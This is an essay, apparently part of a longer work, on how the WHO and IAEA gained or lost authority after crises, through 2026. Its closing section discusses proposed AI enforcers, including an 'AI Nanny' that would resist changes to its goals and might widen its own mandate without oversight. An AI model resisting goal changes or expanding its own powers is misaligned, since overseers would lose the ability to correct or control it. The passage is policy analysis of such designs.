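The first version of the regulations, from 1951, covered cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, relapsing fever and typhus, according to *IHR amendments and the “pandemic agreement” an Israeli perspective*. By the early 1980s only cholera, plague and yellow fever remained on the list. A government had to tell the WHO about any outbreak of a listed disease and provide certain services at its ports, such as ridding ships of rats. In return, the regulations limited the restrictions other governments could place on its travelers and goods.

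Governments broke both halves of this bargain. They often failed to report outbreaks, and they often imposed excessive restrictions on countries that had one (Fidler 2004, *Revision of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations*). Each failure encouraged the other, because a country that expected to lose tourists and exports had good reason not to report an outbreak. The WHO could do little when a government stayed silent, because the rules restricted its surveillance to information from governments (Baker and Fidler 2006, *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*). The list also left out newer threats such as Ebola and AIDS. In 1995 the Assembly told the WHO's staff to begin revising the rules.

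### Warnings without clear authority

SARS, a new respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in late 2002 and spread to more than two dozen countries. It was not on the list of diseases that the International Health Regulations required countries to report. On March 15, 2003, the WHO issued a global alert, which it called "a rare emergency travel advisory". In April it advised people to postpone trips to Hong Kong and the Chinese province of Guangdong, and later to Toronto.

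Fidler writes in *Developments involving SARS, International Law, and Infectious Disease Control* (2003) that neither the regulations nor the WHO's constitution expressly allowed such alerts. The word "rare" suggests that the WHO had issued a few before, so its staff may have been extending an old practice more than inventing a new one. Canada protested the warning about Toronto but did not dispute the WHO's right to issue warnings. Fidler counts this as the only protest, but Kreuder-Sonnen reports that China also objected fiercely.

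Travelers, airlines and companies could act on the warnings directly, so the warnings had an effect without the consent of the governments concerned. This was unusual, because most powers of international bodies depend on member states to carry out decisions.

In a May 2003 resolution, the World Health Assembly asked the WHO's director-general to use unofficial reports of outbreaks, alert the world to serious threats, and work with national authorities on studies at outbreak sites. The *Washington Post* called this the first significant expansion of the WHO's power in more than three decades. Fidler was more skeptical, because the resolution was not binding, most of it described what the WHO already did, and future alerts had to follow criteria drawn up jointly with member states. But he thought it important that governments had recognized the WHO's authority to issue alerts.

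The WHO staff's draft would have let a team investigate an outbreak "after informing the government concerned", which suggested that the government could not refuse. The Assembly removed that wording. According to the *Post*, the WHO also first proposed writing the new powers into the regulations immediately, but gave up the idea for fear that members would reject the powers.

### The regulations of 2005

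The Assembly adopted new regulations on May 23, 2005, and they took effect in 2007. Governments must always report a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS. They must notify the WHO of any other event within 24 hours if it meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of spreading to other countries, or it carries a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade.

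Suppose a doctor writes online that a hospital is full of unexplained pneumonia cases, which the government has not reported. The WHO can use the doctor's report, but it must ask the government to verify it, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the government declines the WHO's help and the danger is great enough, the WHO can share what it knows with other states.

The director-general can also declare a "public health emergency of international concern". He first consults the affected country's government, but if they have not agreed within 48 hours, he can declare the emergency without its consent after hearing a committee of outside experts. He does not have to follow the committee's advice. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the current director-general, declared an emergency over mpox although nine of the committee's fifteen members opposed it.

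After declaring an emergency, the director-general issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travelers or keeping borders open. The regulations define these as "non-binding advice". They expire after three months unless he extends them, and they may not continue beyond the second annual Assembly after the declaration. Despite these limits, the director-general was still issuing recommendations on polio every few months more than ten years after the WHO declared it an emergency in May 2014. As with American national emergencies, the official who uses the power also decides whether to renew it, though countries can ignore the WHO's recommendations.

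The WHO's members refused to give it some stronger powers. As Fidler describes it, the January 2004 draft would have barred governments from restricting international traffic unless the WHO or another treaty allowed it, and the WHO could have asked them to stop. Under the final regulations, governments can go beyond the WHO's advice if they give scientific reasons, and the WHO can only ask them to reconsider. WHO investigators still need an invitation to enter a country.

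### What SARS added

*The WHO's new emergency powers* (Kreuder-Sonnen and Hanrieder, 2014) treats SARS as a case of self-empowerment, in which an extralegal measure succeeded and became the model for the new law. This account is convincing for only some of the powers, because the revision had begun eight years before the epidemic.

| Power | Before SARS | During SARS | In the 2005 regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
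| Use unofficial reports | In practice from 1998; the Assembly approved in 2001 | Used | Yes |
| Issue global alerts and travel advice | Rare, on unclear authority | Used, against some members' wishes | Yes |
| Declare an international emergency | Not in the old regulations | The director-general declared a "worldwide health threat" | Yes |
| Investigate without consent | No | The staff asked for it | No |

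SARS contributed least to the first power, the use of unofficial reports. The WHO had already built a network to collect and check reports from all kinds of sources. In *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit*, the record of a 2022 conference, David Heymann, who led the WHO's work on infectious diseases in 2003, said that this network grew out of the revision of the International Health Regulations. When the Assembly endorsed the use of unofficial reports in 2003, Heymann described it as a way to see whether countries would "continue to accept this role".

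The case is stronger for alerts and emergency declarations. Fidler found nothing in the earlier law that came close to letting the WHO judge events inside a member's territory. But the absence of these powers from the old regulations does not show that SARS produced them, since the staff might have proposed them anyway. The best test would be to compare the revision draft of February 1998 with the 2005 text, clause by clause. If a power was already in the 1998 draft, SARS could only have sped up its adoption and added political support, whereas SARS may be the reason for a power that first appeared after March 2003.

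SARS still mattered a good deal because it brought speed and support to the revision. The 1998 draft did not win widespread approval, and progress was slow for the next five years. After SARS, members agreed on a text in two years. If they would otherwise have agreed in 2010, for example, the epidemic gave the WHO its new powers five years early, but from 2010 on it had no more authority than it would have had anyway. If they would never have agreed, the added authority is permanent. Agreement before 2010 is quite plausible even without SARS, because a dangerous bird flu was spreading in Asia by 2004 and would have alarmed the same governments.

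The WHO's expansion after SARS was therefore probably a ratchet, but a smaller one than comparing its powers in 2002 and 2005 would suggest. WHO staff mainly drove it at first, acting before they had permission. Member states then chose which parts of the practice to keep, and could have refused all of it.

### The influenza backlash

The WHO first declared an international emergency in April 2009, over a new strain of influenza called swine flu, and in June it announced a pandemic. Kreuder-Sonnen and Hanrieder consider its response excessive and secretive. The WHO did not name the emergency committee's members until the emergency was over, and journalists later found that many had close ties to drug companies, which profited from the declaration. The two scholars also accuse WHO staff of bending the criteria for a pandemic to fit a disease with fairly low mortality, and of advising governments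 to buy vaccines and drugs that they mostly did not need.

Some of this criticism relies on hindsight. In the spring of 2009 nobody knew how deadly the virus would be, and a government that waited to find out could not have ordered vaccine in time. The review committee that the WHO set up found no evidence of malfeasance, but secrecy had made the suspicions hard to answer. The committee demanded more openness, as did the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly in a harsher report.

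By August 2014 the WHO was publishing committee members' names with their advice. Kreuder-Sonnen's later book classifies the influenza powers as restricted, but the restriction was procedural, and member states withdrew none of the powers granted in 2005. Before Covid-19 they amended the regulations only once, in 2014, to recognize that yellow fever vaccination protects for life. As with the Security Council's blacklists, critics won a fairer process but the organization kept its powers.

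### Ebola and the shortage of money

Doctors identified Ebola in Guinea in March 2014. The WHO declared an international emergency on August 8, when nearly 1,000 people had died in West Africa. Two weeks later, Kreuder-Sonnen and Hanrieder praised the response as assertive and transparent. The praise for its transparency was fair, but it was too early to judge how assertive it had been. The following year, an independent panel appointed by the WHO criticized the delay. The backlash of 2010 may have made officials more reluctant to sound an alarm, though a lack of money also hampered them. *The Ebola Outbreak*, a 2016 article, describes persistent budget limits that had led to staff cuts and shifted resources toward programs donors favored.

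In September 2014 the United Nations created a separate mission to coordinate the Ebola response rather than leave it to the WHO alone, and it closed the mission the following July. Members also strengthened the WHO, agreeing to a contingency fund of $100 million in May 2015 and a new emergencies program in 2016. The influenza review had proposed a fund of that size in 2011, but members did not create one until a second crisis had shown why it was needed. The proposal survived from one emergency to the next, much as the American labor rights of 1918 did.

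The changes after Ebola enlarged the WHO and let it send people and money sooner, but gave it no new power to compel governments. Governments did not reliably follow its advice either. The WHO had recommended against general travel bans, yet Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to most people from the worst-affected countries.

### Covid-19 and the proposals that failed

One of the powers the WHO gained in 2005 worked at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On December 31, 2019, its staff picked up a notice from the health authorities in Wuhan and a report on a disease-monitoring website, and the next day they asked the Chinese government for information. The government replied on January 3, after the 24-hour limit had passed, and the WHO could not punish the delay.

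The WHO's director-general declared an emergency on January 30, 2020, and advised against restrictions on travel and trade. Within about three months, nearly every country had restricted travel. During SARS, the WHO had urged travelers to be more cautious, which they could do on their own. In 2020 it urged governments not to impose restrictions while their citizens were frightened, and only governments could follow that advice. The same legal power can therefore have a large effect in one epidemic and little in the next.

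Many governments concluded that the regulations were too weak. In January 2022 the United States proposed a broad set of amendments, partly because it disliked the alternative, a new treaty on pandemics. Other members added their own ideas, and the total passed 300. Negotiators came close to failure but agreed on a much smaller package on June 1, 2024, the last day of that year's Assembly. Most of the proposals that would have constrained states did not survive:

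| Proposal | Outcome in 2024 |
|---|---|
| A lower alert for events short of an emergency | Refused |
| A higher alert, called a "pandemic emergency" | Adopted |
| Removing "non-binding" from the definition of WHO recommendations | Refused |
| Tighter limits on states' own travel and trade measures | Refused, though the director-general can help states settle disputes |
| A committee to check whether states comply | Replaced by a committee that helps them cooperate |
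| A new fund for poorer countries | Replaced by a mechanism to coordinate existing money |

In an emergency, the WHO's director-general must now also assess which vaccines, drugs and equipment countries need, and must work to remove barriers to getting them. Critics object that WHO staff already did such work. The new power to declare a pandemic emergency has few direct consequences so far, but it may matter more later because other agreements can attach duties to the declaration.

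Covid-19 killed far more people than SARS, but it probably added less to the WHO's authority over states. This may be because SARS was over by July 2003 and the WHO seemed to have handled it well, which fits Kreuder-Sonnen's view that visible success helps a power last. Or governments may have already granted, in 2005, most of the authority they were willing to grant. The second explanation would also explain why the WHO gained little legal authority after the influenza pandemic and Ebola. If it is right, an international body can gain a lot of authority from its first serious crisis and very little from later ones.

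### Who has accepted the amendments

The amendments took effect on September 19, 2025, for states that had not rejected them. Eleven states had rejected them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven did so only because their parliaments had not yet approved the amendments, and they planned to withdraw their rejections after approval. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have had political reasons.

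In 2022, members cut the time for rejecting an amendment from 18 months to 10 so that new rules would apply sooner. This may have caused some of these rejections, because under the old limit the seven governments would have had until March 2026 to consult their parliaments.

Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected that earlier change, so the longer limit still applied to them. Nass (2026) reports in *Who Else Rejected the 2024 IHR Amendments?* that New Zealand and Slovakia rejected the 2024 amendments in March 2026. Nass opposes the amendments, and her list is partly guesswork, so the reported rejections need official confirmation. Even if all four countries stayed out along with the rest of the original eleven, the amendments would bind more than 180 of the 197 parties.

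The American government proposed amendments and later rejected them. In July 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, claimed that the amended regulations would let the WHO "order global lockdowns", according to HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025). The claim is wrong because the WHO's recommendations remain non-binding and the regulations recognize each state's right to make its own health laws. But a new administration could reject the text without finding a flaw in it, since an election can change a principal's wishes just as a crisis can.

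### The Pandemic Agreement

Negotiators of the proposed treaty missed their May 2024 deadline because richer and poorer countries disagreed about sharing pathogens, waiving patents and transferring technology, among other subjects (NUS Centre for International Law, 2024). The Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement a year later. It contains an explicit statement that the WHO gains no authority to change national laws or to impose vaccine mandates, travel bans or lockdowns.

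The Pandemic Agreement has been adopted, but it will bind only the states that ratify it, and only once 60 have done so. South Centre (2025), a research body run by developing countries, contrasts this procedure with that of the regulations, which bind members unless they object. The choice of procedure can matter more than the strength of governments' views. If only one in ten of 196 governments filed any paperwork, whatever they thought of a text, an amendment to the regulations would still bind about 176 states. Only about 20 would ratify a treaty, too few for the Pandemic Agreement to take effect.

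Members left the most disputed part of the agreement, a system for sharing pathogens, to an annex, and no state can sign or ratify the agreement until they finish it, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. Under this system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO up to a fifth of their vaccines, drugs and tests during a pandemic emergency, at least half of that share as a donation, and the WHO would distribute them by need. This would give the WHO real influence over who gets a scarce vaccine and make the director-general's new power to declare a pandemic emergency much more valuable.

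Richer countries want researchers to have anonymous access to the genetic sequences, as Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports. Poorer countries fear that anonymity would make it impossible to force a company to share a vaccine it developed from a sequence. An eighth round of talks in September 2026 ended without agreement on which laboratories and databases should take part or how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to the advocacy group Third World Network's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). After the ninth round, in November, members were aiming to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

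Political support for pandemic preparedness remains broad. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on the subject with 153 states in favor and only the United States, Israel and Argentina against, as Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026) reports. But voting for a declaration commits a government to much less than ratifying an agreement that obliges it to share vaccines or pathogens.

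### Money, members and compliance

The WHO's resources and membership have shrunk since 2005, but its legal powers have not. President Trump gave notice in 2020 that the United States would withdraw, and President Biden canceled the withdrawal the next January. Trump restarted the process in January 2025, and the United States left a year later. Argentina also announced in 2025 that it would leave.

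The United States had been the WHO's largest donor. In May 2025 the Assembly that adopted the Pandemic Agreement also approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than the $5.3 billion first proposed. Members also raised their regular dues by 20 percent, but this replaced only part of the lost money. Whether the WHO appears to have advanced or retreated that month therefore depends on whether one studies its legal texts or its budget.

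The legal effect of the American withdrawal is less certain than the financial one. The United States rejected the amendments while it was still a member, so it remained under the 2005 regulations. It is debatable whether those regulations still bind it, because they applied to it as a member, and states outside the WHO take part only if they choose to. If the regulations no longer bind the United States, the withdrawal has reduced the WHO's authority over it more than the rejection did.

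Within months, the weakened organization faced a new Ebola epidemic. In May 2026 the WHO declared an international emergency over an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda of a type of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment, but judged that it was not yet a pandemic emergency. It also advised governments not to close borders or restrict travel, because such measures would push people to informal crossings that are harder to monitor, according to Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026).

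The United States imposed entry restrictions anyway, as HealthDay's *Ebola Outbreaks in Africa Trigger Global Health Emergency, U.S. Travel Warnings* (2026) reports. The restrictions are weak evidence about the value of membership, since Australia and Canada restricted travel in 2014 while they were members. The withdrawal probably matters more for the exchange of information and the WHO's ability to pay for a response.

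By November 17 the epidemic had more than 11,000 reported cases and 5,400 deaths, according to the WHO (2026). Ten days later the WHO (2026) updated its recommendations and called for better security in the affected areas and faster research, neither of which it can order.

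## Inspection rights that states can refuse: the IAEA since Chernobyl

WHO investigators need an invitation to enter a country, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a legal right to inspect nuclear plants in most of the world. For that reason, some proposals for an AI regulator use the IAEA as a model. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. A General Conference of all its members and a Board of 35 governments oversee it.

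The Chernobyl accident, the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, and the Fukushima accident each put pressure on the IAEA's member states to strengthen the agency. Each time, the members formally decided what authority to grant, so the staff did not expand the agency's authority on their own.

### What ordinary safeguards cover

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Each state must then declare its nuclear material and facilities, give the agency the design of each plant, and report the material that enters and leaves.

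Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 300 and ships 500. It should have 800 left. Inspectors count and weigh the containers, take samples, and check the seals and cameras they installed on earlier visits. If they find 790 kilograms, they have to decide whether the ten-kilogram difference is due to measurement error or theft. The IAEA (2025) carried out more than 3,000 such inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024.

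This works well for material that a state has declared. The agreements legally cover undeclared material too, but on routine visits inspectors may go only to agreed points inside declared facilities. The IAEA can ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere if a state's information seems inadequate, but before 1991 it had never used that right to look for a secret plant.

### Chernobyl: a duty to warn

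A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government told other countries nothing for more than two days, until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout.

Five months after the Chernobyl accident, the IAEA's members adopted two treaties. Under the first, a state must promptly warn, directly or through the IAEA, any country that an accident might seriously affect. The second sets the terms on which states can ask for and give emergency help. The treaty on warnings took effect quickly, on October 27, 1986, because it needed the consent of only three states, compared with 60 for the WHO's Pandemic Agreement.

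Negotiators moved fast partly because they had a text to start from. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the IAEA convened experts to write guidelines on both subjects, which it published in 1984 and 1985. Governments had been content to leave those guidelines voluntary, so Chernobyl probably explains why the duties became binding.

Some governments wanted binding safety standards for reactors but did not get them. The IAEA took on the job of passing on warnings and arranging help, but gained no right to inspect reactors for safety. Members of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety report to one another every few years, but no inspector checks their reports.

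### Iraq: a search for undeclared plants

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969 and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had been running a large secret program to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a site where the IAEA had regularly inspected other buildings.

The Security Council responded by giving the IAEA extraordinary powers that applied only in Iraq. The IAEA had to find the weapons program and destroy or remove it, and Iraq had to let inspectors go wherever they wished. Inspectors left in 1998, returned in 2002, and left again just before the American invasion of March 2003. The Council ended their mandate in 2007.

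Changes for other countries came more slowly, and the Board made some of them under the existing agreements. In 1992 it asked states to send in the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) explains that the old rule required this only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The Board also reaffirmed the IAEA's right to special inspections. When the IAEA requested one in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

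That year the staff began a reform program that they hoped to finish within two years. They separated measures that the agreements already allowed, such as taking environmental samples at declared plants, from measures that needed new legal authority. IMF staff later took a similar approach, steering their reforms toward decisions by the IMF's Board instead of treaty amendments. But the IAEA's staff had to ask for new authority, because Iraq had shown that the agency lacked the right to look beyond declared facilities. States with large nuclear industries worried about cost and commercial secrets, and the IAEA's Board did not approve the Model Additional Protocol until May 1997.

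The sequence resembles Higgs's pattern, spread over many countries. The powers over Iraq were very strong and eventually ended, but a weaker version became available everywhere else. Iraq may not have been the only reason for the change, though. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's declarations did not match the samples they had taken, which would have been an argument for similar reforms even if Iraq's program had stayed hidden.

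### Fukushima: a voluntary plan

In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. In June the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, proposed that international experts review the safety of randomly chosen reactors, covering about one in ten over three years. At that rate the average reactor would have been reviewed once every thirty years, but its operator could not have predicted or postponed the review.

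The members endorsed an action plan that September, but it only encouraged countries with nuclear plants to invite a review. Germany and Switzerland, among others, had wanted more, while the United States, China and India preferred to leave safety to each country. Switzerland then proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require that new plants be built to limit radioactive releases and that old ones be upgraded toward the same standard. In February 2015 the convention's members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

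| Shock | What reformers wanted | Time to agreement | What became binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Warnings, emergency help, safety standards | 5 months | Warnings and terms for help, for states that joined the treaties |
| Iraq, 1991 | Access beyond declared facilities | 6 years | Wider access, in each state that accepts it |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Random safety reviews | 6 months | Nothing |

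Because the Fukushima plan imposed no obligations on governments, they settled it in six months. The Additional Protocol took six years because it gave inspectors new rights.

The WHO may have made only small gains after SARS because its members had already granted most of what they were willing to grant. The two nuclear accidents fit this explanation, since the first produced treaties and the second did not. But the IAEA's largest gain came from its second crisis, which was in a different field. If there is a limit to what members will grant, it seems to apply to a particular subject and not to the organization as a whole.

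Which states would bear the burden may matter more. A duty to report accidents requires nothing of a government until an accident happens. The Additional Protocol mainly burdens states without nuclear weapons, and the United States, which pushed hard for it, accepts it only on terms it chose itself. Compulsory safety reviews would have fallen mostly on the countries with the most reactors, including the United States, China and Russia. Three cases are too few to prove this, but they fit Kreuder-Sonnen's view that international bodies rarely gain powers that the strongest states oppose.

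### What the Additional Protocol adds

The protocol is a separate agreement between the IAEA and one state, and it gives inspectors James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) calls "further inspection authority". It works in several steps:

1. Within 180 days, the state sends a much wider declaration. This covers uranium mines, factories that make parts for centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. The state updates it each year.
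2. The IAEA compares the declaration with its own inspection results, satellite images and trade records.
3. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for another inspection. They can also visit other declared places to settle a question.
4. They can ask to take environmental samples at a place the state never declared. If the state cannot let them in, it must try to satisfy them in another way, for instance by offering a spot nearby.
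5. If everything fits, the IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use. Without the protocol, it can vouch only for the declared material.

Suppose a satellite image shows a new power line running to an unmarked building beside a declared reactor. Under ordinary safeguards, an inspector at the reactor has no routine right to enter that building. Under the protocol, she can request access during her visit and enter two hours later. The state may cover sensitive equipment first, but it has little time to remove traces of uranium, which can stay on surfaces for years.

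### The states outside it

At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the safeguards agreement, and four had neither. The number with both was up from 136 in 2023, as reported by Nuclear Engineering International.

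A state can take as long as it likes to bring an additional protocol into force. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), which lists the dates for each country, shows that Australia did so within three months of the Board's approval in 1997. The Board approved Algeria's protocol in 2004, but Algeria didn't sign it until 2018, and it was still not in force at the end of 2024.

Some governments object on principle. Brazil, which enriches uranium, opposes making the voluntary Additional Protocol the standard for everyone, Hiroshima for Peace reports. South Africa applies the protocol and wants every state to join, but agrees that it is voluntary. A draft document for an NPT review conference called joining a "sovereign decision" but said that a state is bound by its protocol once it is in force.

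Because joining is voluntary, the gap in coverage is worse than the 73 percent figure suggests. Suppose ten of the 188 states were planning secret nuclear work. If their plans didn't affect whether they joined, about three of them would be among the 51 states outside the protocol. But governments planning such work have the strongest reason to stay out, and if all ten did, the protocol wouldn't apply to any of the states whose secret work it was meant to detect.

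Refusal would then be a weak warning sign. A state outside the protocol would have a 20 percent chance of hiding something, compared with 5 percent for a state picked at random. In reality, many states outside the protocol have hardly any nuclear material and little reason to take on the paperwork.

The Board cannot close such gaps on its own. States with very little nuclear material can sign a "small quantities protocol" that spares them most inspections. In 2005 the Board decided that the original text was a weakness and approved a stricter one, but it could not rewrite agreements already in force. At the end of 2024, 15 states still had the old text, and the IAEA no longer draws conclusions about them.

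### Iran before the strikes

Iran has had a comprehensive agreement since 1974. It signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 but never brought it into force, and has applied it voluntarily for about seven of the 23 years since:

| Period | Ordinary inspections | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| December 2003–February 2006 | Yes | Applied voluntarily |
| February 2006–January 2016 | Yes | Not applied |
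| January 2016–February 2021 | Yes | Applied voluntarily |
| February 2021–June 2025 | Yes | Not applied |
| Late 2025–February 2026 | Some undamaged sites | Not applied |
| June–November 2026 | Bushehr power plant only | Not applied |

The second voluntary period began under Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six powers and ended in February 2021, almost three years after the United States left the deal. The IAEA also lost access that month to the workshops where Iran makes centrifuges. A diplomatic dispute caused these losses, more than four years before the strikes of June 2025.

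The IAEA could still count declared uranium. It estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, on June 13, 2025. By the IAEA's usual measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

### Iran since June 2025

On June 12, 2025, the Board found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors were due to visit it on June 13, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Israel attacked that morning, and the visit never took place. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is.

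The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on June 22. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September. The director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board in November that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones (IAEA, 2025).

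On November 20 the Board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, writes that the resolution prompted Iran to cancel the Cairo agreement. The Board had a good case for pressing Iran, since finding the uranium is the most urgent task, but the inspectors lost a procedure that had begun to work as a result.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and inspections stopped. They resumed in June, but only at the Bushehr power plant. Damage does not fully explain this restriction, because 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities had escaped the strikes of June 2025. Three of those are at Bushehr, and inspectors could not enter any of the other ten. Iran says that the threat of further attacks makes normal inspections impossible. That is a more plausible reason than damage for closing undamaged facilities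 to inspectors, but closing them also gives Iran something to bargain with.

Inspectors nearly regained access that summer. The American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on June 17 under which Iran's enriched uranium might be diluted with IAEA supervision. Grossi signaled that his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* (2026), but Iran's deputy foreign minister denied any such plan, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). President Trump declared the memorandum dead on July 8, a date given in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of the IAEA's November report.

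On September 9 the Board used its strongest remaining tool, referring Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. It was the first referral of Iran in 20 years. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China, which voted against it, can veto any sanctions.

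The IAEA has kept all its legal powers in Iran. Iran's safeguards agreement remains in force, and the IAEA insists that Iran cannot suspend it. The agency's task has also grown. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of older Security Council resolutions that order Iran to stop all enrichment. The resolutions came back into effect in late September, although Russia and China deny that they apply. The IAEA's Board now wants regular reports on whether Iran is obeying them, and each time the agency replies that it cannot tell. Its legal powers in Iran are slightly larger than they were before the strikes, but its inspectors can enter far fewer places.

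In its November report the IAEA said it could not conclude that there had been "no diversion" of declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That conclusion concerns what inspectors have been able to see, and the missing information does not mean that Iran is building a bomb. The IAEA proposed that Iran readmit inspectors in gradual steps. On November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy (2026) in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

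Inspectors can sometimes gain access during a war. In September 2022 the IAEA stationed staff at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian troops had occupied. No treaty entitled the agency to keep a permanent team there, but Ukraine wanted the staff at the plant and Russia let them in.

Iran's terms are harder to meet. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on November 29, 2026, that the IAEA could not demand inspections of threatened or bombed sites while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Grossi has said repeatedly that nobody should attack a nuclear facility, but Iran wants him to condemn two IAEA members. Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026) adds that Iran will discuss the bombed sites only as part of a final agreement,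 after the United States has taken practical steps toward lifting sanctions that the IAEA has no power to lift.

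## Would an AI enforcer be given new tasks after each crisis?

Iran can keep IAEA inspectors out of its bombed sites because the agency cannot force its way in. Proposals for an AI enforcer differ on whether a state or company could keep the enforcer out, and on who could change its mandate. No such body exists yet, so predictions about its growth have to rely on these proposals and on the record of older organizations. Governments' responses to the AI incidents of 2026 provide some early evidence.

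### Three designs

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, called for something like an IAEA in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). An international authority would oversee every AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers used a model. The three wanted it to focus on threats to humanity's survival and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country. They did not explain how the authority's members could widen or narrow that mandate.

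Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a stricter plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, and would track the specialized chips that training requires. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify. The plan lets a technical body revise the limits, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation and a fixed limit would gradually stop working.

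The third design is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be a world government or an AI system. A minimal singleton would have final authority over only a few rules, such as a ban on building a rival to itself, and would leave the rest to others.

AI researcher Ben Goertzel described a system of this general kind in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012). His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of many robots. Its designers would strongly inhibit it from changing its own goals, and it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Its goals would include abolishing disease and scarcity, so it would not be minimal.

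| Design | Who decides | What it enforces | How the mandate can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA-style agency | Member governments, through the agency's staff | Safety standards for the most powerful systems | Not specified |
| US–China treaty | The coalition's governments, with a technical body | Limits on training and research | The technical body can revise limits; new subjects would need the governments' consent |
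| AI Nanny | The AI, following goals its designers wrote | Those goals, including a ban on threatening technologies | The AI resists changes, and its control ends within 200 years |

People would run the first two, even if they used software to watch the chips. Governments could vote to give such an agency more power, or its staff could interpret the rules broadly. Governments could also cut its budget or ignore its decisions, as they have done with the WHO. An AI system with its own robots and surveillance might not need governments' money or cooperation, which would remove two of the main restraints on international bodies.

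An AI system's mandate could grow in two ways. After a crisis, the people who control its software could give it a new goal, which would be a ratchet if the goal outlasted the crisis. Or the system could conclude that an existing goal requires it to do more. The AI Nanny, for instance, would have to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to pursue its other goals. In an emergency, those technologies might include private encryption or an independent power supply. This would be closer to mission creep, and there would be no vote to show when it happened.

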